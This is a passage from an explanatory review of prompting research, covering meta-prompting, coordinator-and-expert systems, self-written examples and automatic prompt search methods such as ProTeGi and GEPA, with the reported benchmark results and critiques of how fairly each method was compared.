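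The comparison also lacks a plain zero-shot prompt. The MATH template includes "Let's think step by step", and that sentence alone might have produced much of the gain. We would need a score for that sentence alone, on the same model and with the same marking, to find out what the rest of the template added.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that a good template can make a large base model follow instructions without further training. Qwen may have followed the template unusually well because Bai and colleagues had mixed instruction data into its original training text, though they removed instruction samples that overlapped with the benchmarks' test questions. A base model trained without instruction data might not follow the template as well.

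In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues stressed that Qwen-72B scored 46.3% on MATH, beating an early GPT-4's 42.5%. In their 2026 revision, they caution that such comparisons between models are not controlled. The MATH and GSM8K scores also measure only accuracy, so they don't test the claim about bias.

### Having the model write the template

A model can also write or improve the template, which Zhang and colleagues call recursive meta-prompting. Their revised text describes a three-stage loop. A model proposes an edit to the current prompt. A validation stage then checks that the edit is well formed and that the result still fits a declared format, such as one with fields for the problem, the reasoning and the final answer. If the edit passes, the system applies it and records it in a history. A model then uses the resulting prompt to answer questions. One of the instructions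 Zhang and colleagues give the proposing model is to shorten a prompt while keeping its main purpose.

They describe this in the language of category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the transformations between them. Let M be the rule that assigns a prompt to every task. Suppose f changes one task into a second and g changes the second into a third. If M is what mathematicians call a functor, then

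M(g ∘ f) = M(g) ∘ M(f)

where g ∘ f means f followed by g. For instance, f might change "solve a word problem" into "solve it and check the answer", and g might add "in French". According to the equation, it makes no difference whether we adapt the prompt for both changes at once or one at a time. Zhang and colleagues assume that M has this property, and the assumption concerns only the prompts. As they acknowledge, the model may still fail to follow a prompt, and its answers to two related prompts may not agree.

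The theory covers the history of edits in a similar way. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are edits, then

(s₁ · s₂) · s₃ = s₁ · (s₂ · s₃)

so it doesn't matter how we group them. Their order can matter, though. If one edit adds a sixth step that checks the units and another deletes everything after the fifth step, the check survives only if the deletion comes first. Zhang and colleagues state that the equation does not guarantee that the loop will ever stop or that the edits will make answers more accurate. Only experiments can settle that.

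Meta-prompts also borrow from type theory, which classifies expressions by the kind of thing they stand for. Asking a model in ordinary language to include a field for the final answer doesn't guarantee that it will. A program can check whether the field is there, but that check doesn't show whether the answer is right.

Their most striking result was a score of 100% on 1,362 Game of 24 puzzles. The original version compared this with 49% for the best of 100 chains of thought and 74% for a method in which the model explores many partial solutions. GPT-4 got its score by writing a single Python program that searched for a solution to each puzzle, and the revised version accordingly calls this a case study in writing a program. As a test of the prompt, the result is closer to one success than to 1,362, because one program produced all the answers. The revision also includes a corrected program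 with a stricter check of its answers, and says that confirming the original 100% would require the original files.

### A coordinator and its experts

Suzgun and Kalai gave the language model a larger role in designing prompts. Their system, which they tested mainly on GPT-4, works as follows.

1. The software gives the question to a coordinating model, together with a standing set of instructions.
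2. The coordinator writes either a final answer or a request to an expert, such as "Expert Mathematician", with full instructions for that expert.
3. If it wrote a request, the software sends only those instructions to a fresh copy of the same model.
4. The software adds the expert's reply to the coordinator's history, and the process repeats.

If the coordinator writes neither an answer nor a request, it receives an error message. Its instructions are to have an expert, preferably two, confirm the answer and to finish within 15 rounds. They also include a sample request for the distance between two points, to show the format. The method is still zero-shot because the sample doesn't include a solution and the instructions are the same for every task.

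The eight tasks ranged from chess to poetry. In "geometric shapes", the model must name a shape from the code that draws it. The last column of the table is for a version in which one of the experts could write and run Python programs.

| Task | Plain zero-shot | "Step by step" | Coordinator | Coordinator with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate in one move | 36.4 | 32.8 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| Game of 24 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 67.0 |
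| Geometric shapes | 56.8 | 69.2 | 58.4 | 59.2 |
| School mathematics in several languages | 84.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 84.0 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Programming puzzles | 31.1 | 36.3 | 32.7 | 45.8 |
| Writing sonnets | 62.0 | 71.2 | 77.6 | 79.6 |
| Sorting words | 80.4 | 83.6 | 84.0 | 99.6 |
| Average | 54.8 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 72.9 |

With Python, the coordinator averaged 18.1 points more than plain prompting. (The abstract gives 17.1, which doesn't match the averages.) Python contributed 11.5 of the 18.1 points, including 7 from the Game of 24. The simpler prompts had no access to Python, so we can't tell how well a single prompt asking for a program would have done.

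Without Python, the coordinator's lead over "Let's think step by step" was only 2.3 points, and it depended on the chess task. On the other seven tasks, "Let's think step by step" did slightly better on average, at 62.9% to 62.0%. Its clearest win was on geometric shapes, where it beat even the coordinator with Python by ten points. Suzgun and Kalai had expected GPT-4 to write programs to identify the shapes, but it didn't. Without Python, it mostly consulted graphic designers and geometers, though an expert on the drawing code might have been more useful.

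Suzgun and Kalai credit part of the method's success to "fresh eyes". They argue that an expert that hasn't seen an earlier mistake is less likely to repeat it, and the harm that Cheng and colleagues found from wrong drafts supports this. But Suzgun and Kalai's own results are mixed. They also tested multi-persona prompting, in which several characters discuss the problem in a single text that all of them can see. It averaged 57.7%, less than the coordinator without Python, but did much better on the Game of 24 (25.0% compared with 11.0%) and on multi-step arithmetic (91.6% compared with 84.8%). Isolating the experts also has a drawback, because the coordinator sometimes left out information that an expert needed.

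The method had some benefits that don't show in the averages. On mathematics questions in other languages, the coordinator usually had the problem translated into English first, without being told to. In the version with Python, scores rose by 4 to 6 points in Bengali and Telugu, the two languages in which GPT-4 had done worst. The coordinator was also more likely to report that it had found no solution. On 100 Game of 24 puzzles, it did so 15 times without Python and 9 times with it, compared with twice for plain prompting. Every puzzle had a solution, but reporting failure is less misleading than giving a wrong answer.

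These benefits were expensive because, with Python, a question took about three to six rounds on average, depending on the task, and the history grew with each round. The weaker GPT-3.5 gained on sonnets and chess but did not consistently beat the simpler prompts elsewhere. The experiment compared only zero-shot methods, so it didn't test whether a few solved examples would have worked as well for less money.

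### Rewriting the prompt for each question

Other methods set the procedure before the model starts answering. Plan-and-solve prompting has the model write a plan first, step-back prompting has it consider a more general question, and Self-Discover has it assemble a procedure from a list of reasoning strategies. In *Instances Need More Care*, Srivastava, Huang and colleagues (2023) went further and rewrote the prompt for each question.

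PRoMPTed uses two models. One answers the question from a plain prompt. The other reads both the prompt and the answer, explains what may be wrong with the prompt, names the type of task and writes a better prompt. The first model then answers the new prompt. This continues until the rewriting model judges the answer correct, makes no further changes or reaches the limit of three rounds. The process took about two rounds on average.

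With GPT-4 in both roles, the average score on 13 datasets was 76.4%, compared with 57.5% for plain prompts and 70.2% for "Let's think step by step". To test whether some of the advantage came simply from a second attempt, Srivastava and colleagues also had a model criticise and revise the answer instead of the prompt. That averaged 70.8%, so rewriting the prompt seems to have contributed to the gain.

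The rewriter could in principle solve the problem and put the solution in the new prompt. This is hard to rule out because many of the rewritten prompts contained relevant facts and hints. But when Srivastava and colleagues used the weaker GPT-3.5 to rewrite prompts for GPT-4, the results were as good or sometimes better. If the rewriter had done most of the solving, a weaker one should have made the results worse.

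PRoMPTed is zero-shot only in the sense that the answering model's prompt contains no examples. The rewriter's prompt contains 16 worked examples of how to improve a prompt, taken from ten datasets. To make them, Srivastava and colleagues started with questions that the answering model got wrong. They showed ChatGPT the correct answers and had it suggest new prompts until the answering model succeeded. The method therefore needed labelled data to set up.

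Those examples may matter a great deal. Ten of the 13 datasets involved types of task that the rewriter had seen in its examples, and on these PRoMPTed averaged 78.8%, compared with 68.0% for "step by step". The other three were of unfamiliar types:

| Unfamiliar task | "Step by step" | PRoMPTed |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist multiple-choice questions from MMLU | 88.8 | 91.2 |
| Geometric shapes | 54.4 | 55.2 |
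| Joining the last letters of words | 90.4 | 58.2 |

The first two gains are six and two questions out of 250. On last letters, the general sentence had a nearly perfect score, and rewriting the prompt lowered it by 32 points. The rewriter, like a model that answers questions directly, may do best when its examples resemble the task, but three datasets are too few to prove this. The main comparison also has no few-shot prompt for the answering model.

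## What happens when a model writes its own examples?

PRoMPTed kept examples out of the answering model's prompt, but its rewriter needed 16 of them. A model can instead write its own examples for the question it has to answer. *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023) called this analogical prompting. The prompt is a meta-prompt because its instructions are the same for any problem and the model fills in the examples.

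1. The prompt states the problem and asks for three relevant problems that differ from it and from each other.
2. The model writes those problems and solves each one.
3. It copies out the original problem and solves that.

The model does all of this in one response. In one case, GPT-3.5 had to find the probability that both pilots get fish when a crew of six receives three steak meals and three fish meals at random. It first wrote and solved three problems about drawing coloured balls or marbles from a container without putting them back, then correctly answered 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5.

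The table shows percentage accuracy. The few-shot prompts had five examples for mathematics and three for the other tests.

| Test and model | Plain zero-shot | "Step by step" | Few-shot with chains of thought | Self-written examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| GSM8K, PaLM 2 | 60.8 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 81.7 |
| MATH, GPT-3.5 | 33.0 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 37.3 |
| MATH, PaLM 2 | 27.1 | 29.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |
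| Five BIG-Bench Hard tasks, GPT-3.5 | 48.2 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.2 |
| Programming contests, GPT-3.5 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Programming contests, GPT-4 | 16 | 16 | 17 | 17 |

Self-written examples matched or beat the few-shot prompts in every row, but their leads of about one point on GSM8K could be due to chance. On the programming problems, scores rose to 15% and 19% when the model wrote a short tutorial on the relevant algorithm before its examples.

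The method needs a capable model. On GSM8K, the early text-davinci-001 scored 9% with its own examples and 10% with fixed ones from the training set. The later text-davinci-002 scored 48% with its own examples, compared with 22% with the "step by step" prompt. But Kojima and colleagues had reached 40.7% with that prompt on the same model and benchmark, so most of the 26-point lead probably comes from a weak baseline. For the text-davinci models, Yasunaga and colleagues added a demonstration of how to write examples, so those prompts were not strictly zero-shot.

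### What data do these methods need?

Two earlier methods also had the model produce the examples, but in separate steps. Zhuosheng Zhang, Aston Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced one of them, Auto-CoT, in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*. It sorts a collection of questions without answers into clusters by meaning, usually eight. From each cluster, it takes the question nearest the centre that is short enough and that the model can answer in at most five steps. The model writes each chain of thought after the prompt "Let's think step by step". The examples then go before every test question.

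In *Self-ICL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the model generates the questions too. Given a test question and a task description, it writes three new questions of the same kind. It answers each one separately, without examples. The three question-answer pairs then become the examples for the test question.

| Method | What it needs besides the test question | Are the examples new for each question? |
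|---|---|---|
| Analogical prompting | General instructions | Yes |
| Self-ICL | A description of the task | Yes |
| Auto-CoT | A collection of similar questions, without answers | No |

None of the three methods needs a person to write an example or supply a correct answer, so in that sense all three are zero-shot. Auto-CoT can't help with a single question that arrives on its own, but Zhuosheng Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of it for questions that arrive in batches of 30. On the first batch, it did no better than the "step by step" prompt. After that, it could draw on earlier questions and did about as well as hand-written examples. In Auto-CoT and Self-ICL, however, the prompt for the final answer is a few-shot prompt, so the biases that examples cause may still apply.

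Chen and colleagues tested Self-ICL, in which the model writes its own examples, on 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks with text-davinci-003. Average accuracy rose from 50.8% to 53.9% when the model answered directly, and from 53.2% to 55.5% when it reasoned first. Three real examples also gave 55.5%, but with direct answers. The gains from Self-ICL were smaller on two other models, at 1.1 and 1.2 points. On a task about the timing of events, self-written examples lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 57.6% to 35.6%. Real examples lowered it almost as far, to 39.2%, so most of the drop did not occur because the model had written the examples itself.

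### When a self-written example is wrong

Suppose a shop cuts the price of a £50 coat by 20% and later raises it by 20%. The coat now costs £48, because the price falls to £40 and then rises by £8. A model that is asked for a related problem first might write: "A £100 bag goes down by 10% and then up by 10%. The changes cancel out, so it costs £100." The correct price is £99. If the model then reasons the same way about the coat, it will answer £50.

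We can't tell whether the example caused the wrong answer unless we ask the question again with no example. A model that treats the changes as cancelling out for a bag may make the same mistake for a coat without seeing the bag example. This is a particular weakness of self-written examples, because a model is most likely to write faulty ones for the kinds of question it most needs help with.

Zhuosheng Zhang and colleagues found evidence of such copying. They took 128 arithmetic problems that text-davinci-002 had got wrong with the "step by step" prompt, and tried again with examples whose solutions the model had written. It still failed on 46.9% when the examples were the questions in the dataset most similar to the problem, but on 25.8% when they were random. In one problem, a chef has cooked eight of 15 potatoes, each potato takes nine minutes, and the model must work out how long the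 rest will take. The similar examples were also about chefs, and their solutions wrongly included the potatoes already cooked. The model made the same mistake and answered 135 minutes. With random examples it correctly answered 63, although one of those examples contained an unrelated error.

Even the similar examples were better than none, with 82.8% accuracy on the whole dataset compared with 78.7% for "step by step". Whether faulty examples do more harm than good depends on how common they are. If e is the share of examples that are wrong, and the model's accuracy is a after a correct example and b after a wrong one, then

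overall accuracy = (1 − e) × a + e × b

For instance, if accuracy is 86% with correct examples, 60% with wrong ones and 80% with none, self-written examples help only if fewer than about 23% of them are wrong.

Auto-CoT takes its examples from different clusters because the model's errors were concentrated in certain clusters. In one cluster the model got 52.3% of the questions wrong, compared with 21.3% overall. Spreading the examples out limits how many can share the same mistake. Accuracy held up fairly well even when half of the examples were wrong.

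A correct example can mislead too. Yasunaga and colleagues read 50 right and 50 wrong answers to mathematics problems. The model had written relevant examples with faulty solutions for 9 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, a small difference. For 8 of the wrong answers, the examples were relevant and correct, but the model relied on them too heavily.

Hand-written examples carry risks too. Zhuosheng Zhang and colleagues noted that, in the results of Wei and colleagues, examples by different writers produced scores up to 28.2 points apart on one symbolic task. Across ten benchmarks, Auto-CoT averaged 7.9 points more than the "step by step" prompt and 1.1 more than hand-written examples. The second comparison slightly favors Auto-CoT, because it made new examples for each benchmark, while the same hand-written examples were used for several arithmetic benchmarks.

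These experiments measured accuracy, but did not test whether the mix or order of labels in self-written examples biases a model towards certain answers. They therefore support using self-written examples to save labour, but not to remove label bias.

### Does it matter whether the examples are relevant?

Analogical prompting gets its name from the idea that people solve new problems by recalling similar ones. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, tested whether similarity explains the gains. They changed a few words of the prompt to make GPT-3.5 write examples that were "N/A" (not applicable) to the problem, random examples of the same type, random examples of other types, or biology questions. They used three random samples of 500 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, and the same five BIG-Bench Hard tasks as before. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

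| Self-written examples | GSM8K | MATH | Five BIG-Bench Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 71.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
| "N/A" | 75.5 | 36.1 | 61.9 |
| Random, same type | 75.1 | 36.3 | 60.4 |
| Random, other types | 76.3 | 34.1 | 56.4 |
| Biology | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 |

Relevant examples did best on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks but worst on both mathematics tests, where an unrelated question about photosynthesis apparently helped more than a similar word problem.

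Qin and colleagues suspected that relevant examples were more often wrong because they were harder to solve. They checked 50 model-written MATH examples of each of three types by hand, and 62% of the relevant ones were correct, compared with 72% of the "N/A" ones and 86% of the random mathematics problems. They then put the examples in the prompt and replaced the answers with mostly correct ones from GPT-4. Accuracy with relevant examples rose from 71.2% to 75.2% on GSM8K and from 37.0% to 44.4% on MATH. They concluded that the accuracy of the examples matters, rather than their relevance.

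Their own figures suggest that relevance also matters when the examples are correct. With GPT-4's answers in the examples, relevant examples scored 44.4% on MATH, "N/A" examples 41.2% and random mathematics problems 40.0%. On GSM8K, the three scores were within half a point. Relevance may therefore help on hard problems, where the model is also least able to write correct examples.

The experiment didn't test a prompt without examples, so it can't show that biology questions improve arithmetic. They may only do less damage than faulty word problems. Qin and colleagues also had the model write a few random problems once, checked them by hand and used them for every question. With mathematics problems, this method scored 75.7% on GSM8K and 36.8% on MATH, matching or beating most of the other methods with much less computation. But it requires the human checking that self-written examples were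 meant to avoid.

### Tests on later models

If the content of the examples matters so little, the benefit may come from writing them. In *Not the Example, but the Process*, Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared two setups. In one, the model writes an example and then answers in the same response. In the other, the model receives a self-written example in a new prompt. In the main tests, they told the models to give final answers without any working.

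| Test and model | No example | Writes an example, then answers | Receives a self-written example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1 | 48.8 | 57.9 | 49.1 |
| MATH, GPT-4.1 | 33.3 | 39.4 | 37.4 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o | 49.9 | 54.6 | 50.5 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 33.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| MATH with reasoning, GPT-4o-mini | 75.4 | 76.6 | 72.9 |
| MATH with reasoning, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.2 | 79.1 | 78.7 |

In every row, writing an example helped more than receiving one. The examples in the last two columns weren't identical, so Gwak and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the examples it had written itself. It scored 52.2% on GSM8K, about halfway between its scores with no example and when writing one, so the examples themselves seem to account for about half of the gain there. On MATH they accounted for almost none of it.

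The last two rows matter most in practice because they show results when the model could reason before answering. Writing an example first added only about one point in those rows. Much of the benefit in the other rows may come from having the model write some text before its answer. Even 50 random letters in place of the example raised Llama-3.3-70B's score on GSM8K from 32.7% to 33.8%, though a change this small could be chance.

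By contrast, *Enhancing Reasoning with Collaboration and Memory* (2025) found that analogical prompting was about as accurate when the model retrieved examples it had written for other questions as when it wrote new ones. Analogical prompting did better than ordinary chain of thought on logic problems and questions about coloured objects, but worse at tracking shuffled objects.

The largest recent comparison, *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026), tested eight kinds of prompt on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. On eight models that were not set to reason, analogical prompting had the highest average of the eight prompts, at 53.0%, compared with 52.7% for "step by step" and 48.3% for a direct question. Its lead over "step by step" was not statistically significant. On four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B, it scored 70.5% and the direct question scored 70.8%, and this difference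 was not significant either. The instructions for writing examples mentioned industrial sensors, even for questions about medicine, so a better-suited version might have scored higher.

Preet and colleagues also found that responses to analogical prompts can be scored incorrectly, because each response contains answers to the self-written examples as well as to the real question. Scoring the first answer instead of the last would have lowered the method's measured accuracy from 53.0% to 22.5%.

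### Does the gain survive at equal cost?

Self-written examples use more computation, so a fair test would give the other methods the same amount. Chen and colleagues estimated that running Self-ICL with reasoning cost $203, compared with $29 for "step by step" on the same questions. For about the same money, a user could generate seven chains of thought per question and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Analogical prompting needs only one response, but it has to include several solved problems before the real one.

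The available comparisons of methods with equal compute don't include analogical prompting. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) found that self-consistency was very competitive with more elaborate strategies, such as planning first, though some of those did better on particular models and datasets. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that, on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, repeated sampling beat two methods in which a model criticises and revises its own work.

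The gain seems unlikely to hold up in such a test. Self-ICL added 2.3 points to "step by step" for seven times the compute, whereas sampling many chains added 27 points for PaLM on GSM8K in Kojima and colleagues' experiment. But that experiment used a different model and benchmark, and may have sampled far more than seven chains, so only a direct comparison could settle the question.

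## Does automatic prompt search gain more from instructions or from examples?

A model that writes its own examples gets no feedback on whether they helped. With a set of labelled questions, software can try many prompts and keep the one that scores best. It can also improve instructions and examples under the same rules, so the two can be compared more fairly.

### How the search works

A prompt consists of an instruction I and a list of examples E, which may be empty. Let (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) be n validation questions with their correct answers, and let f(I, E, x) be the model's answer to question x. The prompt's validation accuracy is

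V(I, E) = (1/n) × Σᵢ [f(I, E, xᵢ) = yᵢ]

where the bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The search looks for the prompt with the highest V. Instruction optimisation changes I, and exemplar optimisation changes E. Recursive meta-prompting also edits prompts, but without a validation score.

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, compared four methods of instruction optimisation:

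- APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer) scores a group of instructions, has a language model paraphrase the best ones, and repeats.
- OPRO (Optimization by Prompting), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, shows a model the earlier instructions with their scores and asks for a better one, without telling it how to improve them.
- ProTeGi (Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients) collects questions that the model got wrong. A second model explains how the instruction may have caused the mistakes and rewrites it. ProTeGi also tries paraphrases, and it keeps several of the best versions at each round.
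- PromptAgent works like ProTeGi but plans its rewrites with a more elaborate tree search.

Researchers often call a prompt search's results zero-shot when the final prompt contains no examples. Wan and colleagues object that a search that needs labelled questions is by definition not zero-shot, so its results aren't comparable with those of a prompt that nobody tuned on labelled data, such as "Let's think step by step". They also point out that the search produces examples as a by-product. Whenever the model answers a validation question correctly, the question, reasoning and answer together make a solved example.

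### Instructions against examples on equal budgets

Wan and colleagues ran their main comparison with Google's PaLM 2 on 26 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, counting easier and harder versions of a task separately. They set aside a fifth of each task's questions, usually 50, for the search and tested the final prompts on the rest. Every search started from "Let's think step by step".

All the examples were validation questions that the model had already answered correctly, so nobody had to write any. Some prompts contained three chosen at random. For others, the software searched for a good set of three. It scored eight random sets, kept the best, made eight variants of it by swapping one example at a time, and repeated the process. The table shows average test accuracy in per cent.

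| Instruction | No examples | Three random examples | Three optimised examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 60.3 | 66.9 | 72.9 |
| From OPRO | 63.0 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| From APE | 65.0 | 69.1 | 76.3 |
| From PromptAgent | 65.7 | 67.7 | 72.8 |
| From ProTeGi | 68.1 | 70.8 | 77.3 |

Optimised examples with the original instruction scored 72.9%, compared with 68.1% for the best optimised instruction without examples. Even adding three random examples to the original instruction raised its score more than three of the four instruction searches did. Scores also varied less between instructions when the prompt included optimised examples, with a range of 4.5 points instead of 7.8.

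Each search could score at most 32 prompts on the validation questions, so the 72.9% and 68.1% scores came from searches with the same budget by that measure. The instruction searches also needed a second, stronger model to write the new instructions, which the example search did not. Optimising both instructions and examples gave the best score, 77.3%, but took 64 evaluations. To check whether the extra evaluations explained the higher score, Wan and colleagues split a budget of 32 between instructions and examples. Every split they tried beat using all 32 on either one, and the best split matched or nearly matched the score from 64 evaluations.

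Examples also outperformed instructions with other models and on MMLU. In these comparisons, the instructions came from ProTeGi, and the examples came from a simpler search that tried random sets and kept the best one.

| Test and model | Neither optimised | Instruction only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard, PaLM 2 | 60.3 | 68.1 | 71.2 | 75.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, Gemini 1.0 Pro | 63.1 | 65.9 | 75.8 | 78.3 |
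| BIG-Bench Hard, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75.1 | 80.4 | 83.3 | 84.5 |
| MMLU, PaLM 2 | 65.8 | 69.7 | 72.8 | 72.3 |

More examples were not necessarily better. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 80.4% with every correctly answered validation question in its prompt, less than it scored with three well-chosen ones.

The successful examples seem to have worked by giving the model a procedure to copy. In one task, "web of lies", each person in a chain says whether the previous person lies, and the model must decide whether the last one tells the truth. The best examples worked through the chain one person per line, and they raised PaLM 2's accuracy from 55% to 97%. ProTeGi's instruction alone reached 82%. On a task about spotting sarcasm, where reasoning tends to lower accuracy, the best examples gave the answer immediately. The model did the same, although its instruction told it to proceed in stages.

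The same tendency to imitate lets badly chosen examples bias a model. A search on balanced validation questions should reject most examples that make the model favour one label, because they lower accuracy. But if one label dominates the validation questions, the search may keep examples that make the model favour that label. Wan and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show how much label bias remained.

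### Why validation gains shrink

The prompt with the best validation score usually does worse on new questions, partly because it was lucky. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a rough formula for the luck. Suppose that a search tries k new prompts on n questions and none is really better than the original. The best of them will still appear better by about

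(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where σ is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference in score between a new prompt and the original. In one of their searches, n was 100, k was 9 and σ was 0.181, which gives 3.8 percentage points. With a quarter as many questions, it would be twice as large. The search itself reported a gain of 1.3 points, well within this range, and the chosen prompt then scored 0.8 points below the original on new questions. The formula treats the prompts as independent, which they are not when each is a revision of another, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

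Wan and colleagues found that the generalisation gap, the difference between validation and test accuracy, was smaller for optimised examples than for optimised instructions in every combination of model and benchmark they examined. On MMLU, which has much smaller validation sets, the instruction search raised validation accuracy at least as much as the example search, but much of its gain disappeared on the test set. A better instruction search would therefore not necessarily have matched the example search on test accuracy. One possible reason is that a rewritten instruction can include details of the particular questions it was meant to help with, whereas the example search could only choose among solutions the model had already produced.

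### Examples hidden inside instructions

Some of the optimised instructions contained examples. Wan and colleagues found some in ProTeGi's best instruction for "hyperbaton", a task where the model picks the sentence with its adjectives in the right order. The instruction began with a list of adjective types and a mnemonic, which contradict each other on whether size or opinion comes first. Four worked questions followed, such as a choice between a "small archaic square leather sock" and an "archaic small leather square sock". One still included the text "Label: a Prediction: b", left over from a record of the model's mistakes. The model that wrote the instruction had evidently copied the feedback into it instead of drawing a general lesson.

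They then deleted parts of the instruction and tested what was left.

| Prompt for the adjective task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 55.5 |
| ProTeGi's instruction without the copied examples | 71.0 |
| Only the copied examples | 80.5 |
| ProTeGi's full instruction | 84.5 |
| "Let's think step by step" with three optimised examples | 89.0 |

The copied examples contributed more than the rest of the instruction, although the rest still scored 15.5 points higher than the original sentence. Choosing examples deliberately worked better than copying them by accident. Wan and colleagues report that such copied examples were surprisingly common in high-scoring instructions, so some of the gains in the "no examples" column of the main table may also come from examples.

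### GEPA and the case for instructions

A year later, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite result in *GEPA*. They compared their method mainly with MIPROv2, a widely used method that optimises instructions and examples together. MIPROv2 first has a model propose instructions and collects sets of examples from runs that solved training questions. In this study, it prepared 18 of each. It then tries combinations on the validation questions, using a statistical estimate of which instructions and example sets do well to choose what to try next.

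GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) changes only the instructions. It starts with one simple prompt in its pool and works as follows.

1. For each validation question, it finds the prompts in the pool with the highest score. It sets aside any prompt that another one matches or beats everywhere, and draws one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more questions.
2. It runs the chosen prompt on three training questions and records the model's reasoning, any tool output, the score and written feedback, such as an error message or a list of documents the model failed to find.
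3. A language model reads the prompt and these records, works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
4. If the new prompt does better on the same three questions, GEPA scores it on all the validation questions and adds it to the pool. Otherwise it discards the prompt.
5. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

Suppose prompt A solves validation questions 1, 2 and 3, B solves 1 and 4, and C solves only 1. GEPA drops C because A and B both solve question 1 and each solves others too. A leads or ties on three questions and B on two, so GEPA revises A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. A search that always revised the best prompt would never return to B, even though B solves question 4 and A doesn't.

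The six tests included HotpotQA, which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles; HoVer, where the system must find the articles needed to check a claim; IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its reply; and PUPA, where the model must consult an outside model without revealing private information. Agrawal and colleagues kept GEPA's number of runs within about 10% of MIPROv2's on each test. The table shows GEPA's lead in percentage points. For GPT-4.1 mini, they also ran MIPROv2 without examples.

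| Test | Lead over MIPROv2, Qwen3-8B | Lead over MIPROv2, GPT-4.1 mini | Lead over MIPROv2 without examples, GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 7.0 | 11.0 | 31.0 |
| HoVer | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| IFBench | 2.4 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| PUPA | 10.3 | 11.1 | 2.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| LiveBench-Math | 5.4 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Average | 7.0 | 6.6 | 8.1 |

GEPA scored higher in every comparison, but the AIME test had only 30 problems with five attempts each, so its 8-point lead there is 12 answers out of 150. Its prompts were also up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, because examples take up so much space. Prompts GEPA developed with Qwen3-8B averaged 62.0% on GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 58.7% for prompts MIPROv2 developed on GPT-4.1 mini itself.

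Agrawal and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to newer models, which are better at following instructions and analysing their own failures, and partly to GEPA's design. They also repeated the measurement of the generalisation gap, and this time it was smaller for instructions than for examples.

The MIPROv2 results offer some support for the first explanation, because examples no longer reliably improved even this older method on GPT-4.1 mini. Adding them raised its HotpotQA score from 38% to 58%, but lowered its score by 8.5 points on PUPA, 3.0 on HoVer and 2.9 on IFBench. Averaged over the five tests other than HotpotQA, MIPROv2 scored 2.2 points higher without examples.

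But better models can't be the whole explanation. When Agrawal and colleagues made GEPA always revise its best prompt, its average on four tests with Qwen3-8B dropped from 61.3% to 54.9%, just below MIPROv2's 55.1%. Both versions of GEPA used the same model, so GEPA's lead there depended on how it chose prompts to revise. Written feedback wasn't enough on its own either. TextGrad, another method that rewrites instructions, received the same feedback and averaged 59.1% on GPT-4.1 mini, barely more than MIPROv2.

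The experiment also didn't test GEPA's instructions together with optimised examples. Combining optimised instructions and examples worked best in most of the earlier comparisons, so examples might still improve GEPA's prompts, even though GEPA beat one method that optimises both.

### Do GEPA's instructions contain examples too?

Agrawal and colleagues contrast GEPA's prompts, which often consist of detailed rules, with the copied examples in earlier work. The prompt they print for HotpotQA is mostly rules for writing a second search query, but one rule includes an illustration. If the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for something like "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". This case is so specific that it probably came from a training question. GEPA's meta-prompt encourages such borrowing by instructing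 the rewriting model to include any specialised facts about the task in the new instruction.

Other GEPA prompts contain similar fragments. In *Identifying Effective Strategies in Prompt Evolution for Stress and Emotion Prediction*, Yi, Yi and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to find prompts for recognising stress in Reddit posts. One prompt listed phrases that suggest stress, including "how do I keep going with this girl?" A full example would be longer, with a whole post and its label. A later revision of the selected prompt removed five illustrative phrases, tightened a rule and reordered the text, and its macro-F1 score on the development data fell from 85.0 to 78.5. Removing the phrases may have contributed to the drop, but the other changes could also explain it. To find out, someone would have to delete only the example material, as Wan and colleagues did.

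The choice of labelled examples influences the result of an instruction search, even when the final prompt contains none of them. In each round of GEPA, *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) replaced at most one of the three training questions with one aimed at the current prompt's weaknesses. This raised average validation scores across six benchmarks without increasing the budget.

### When does the advantage hold?

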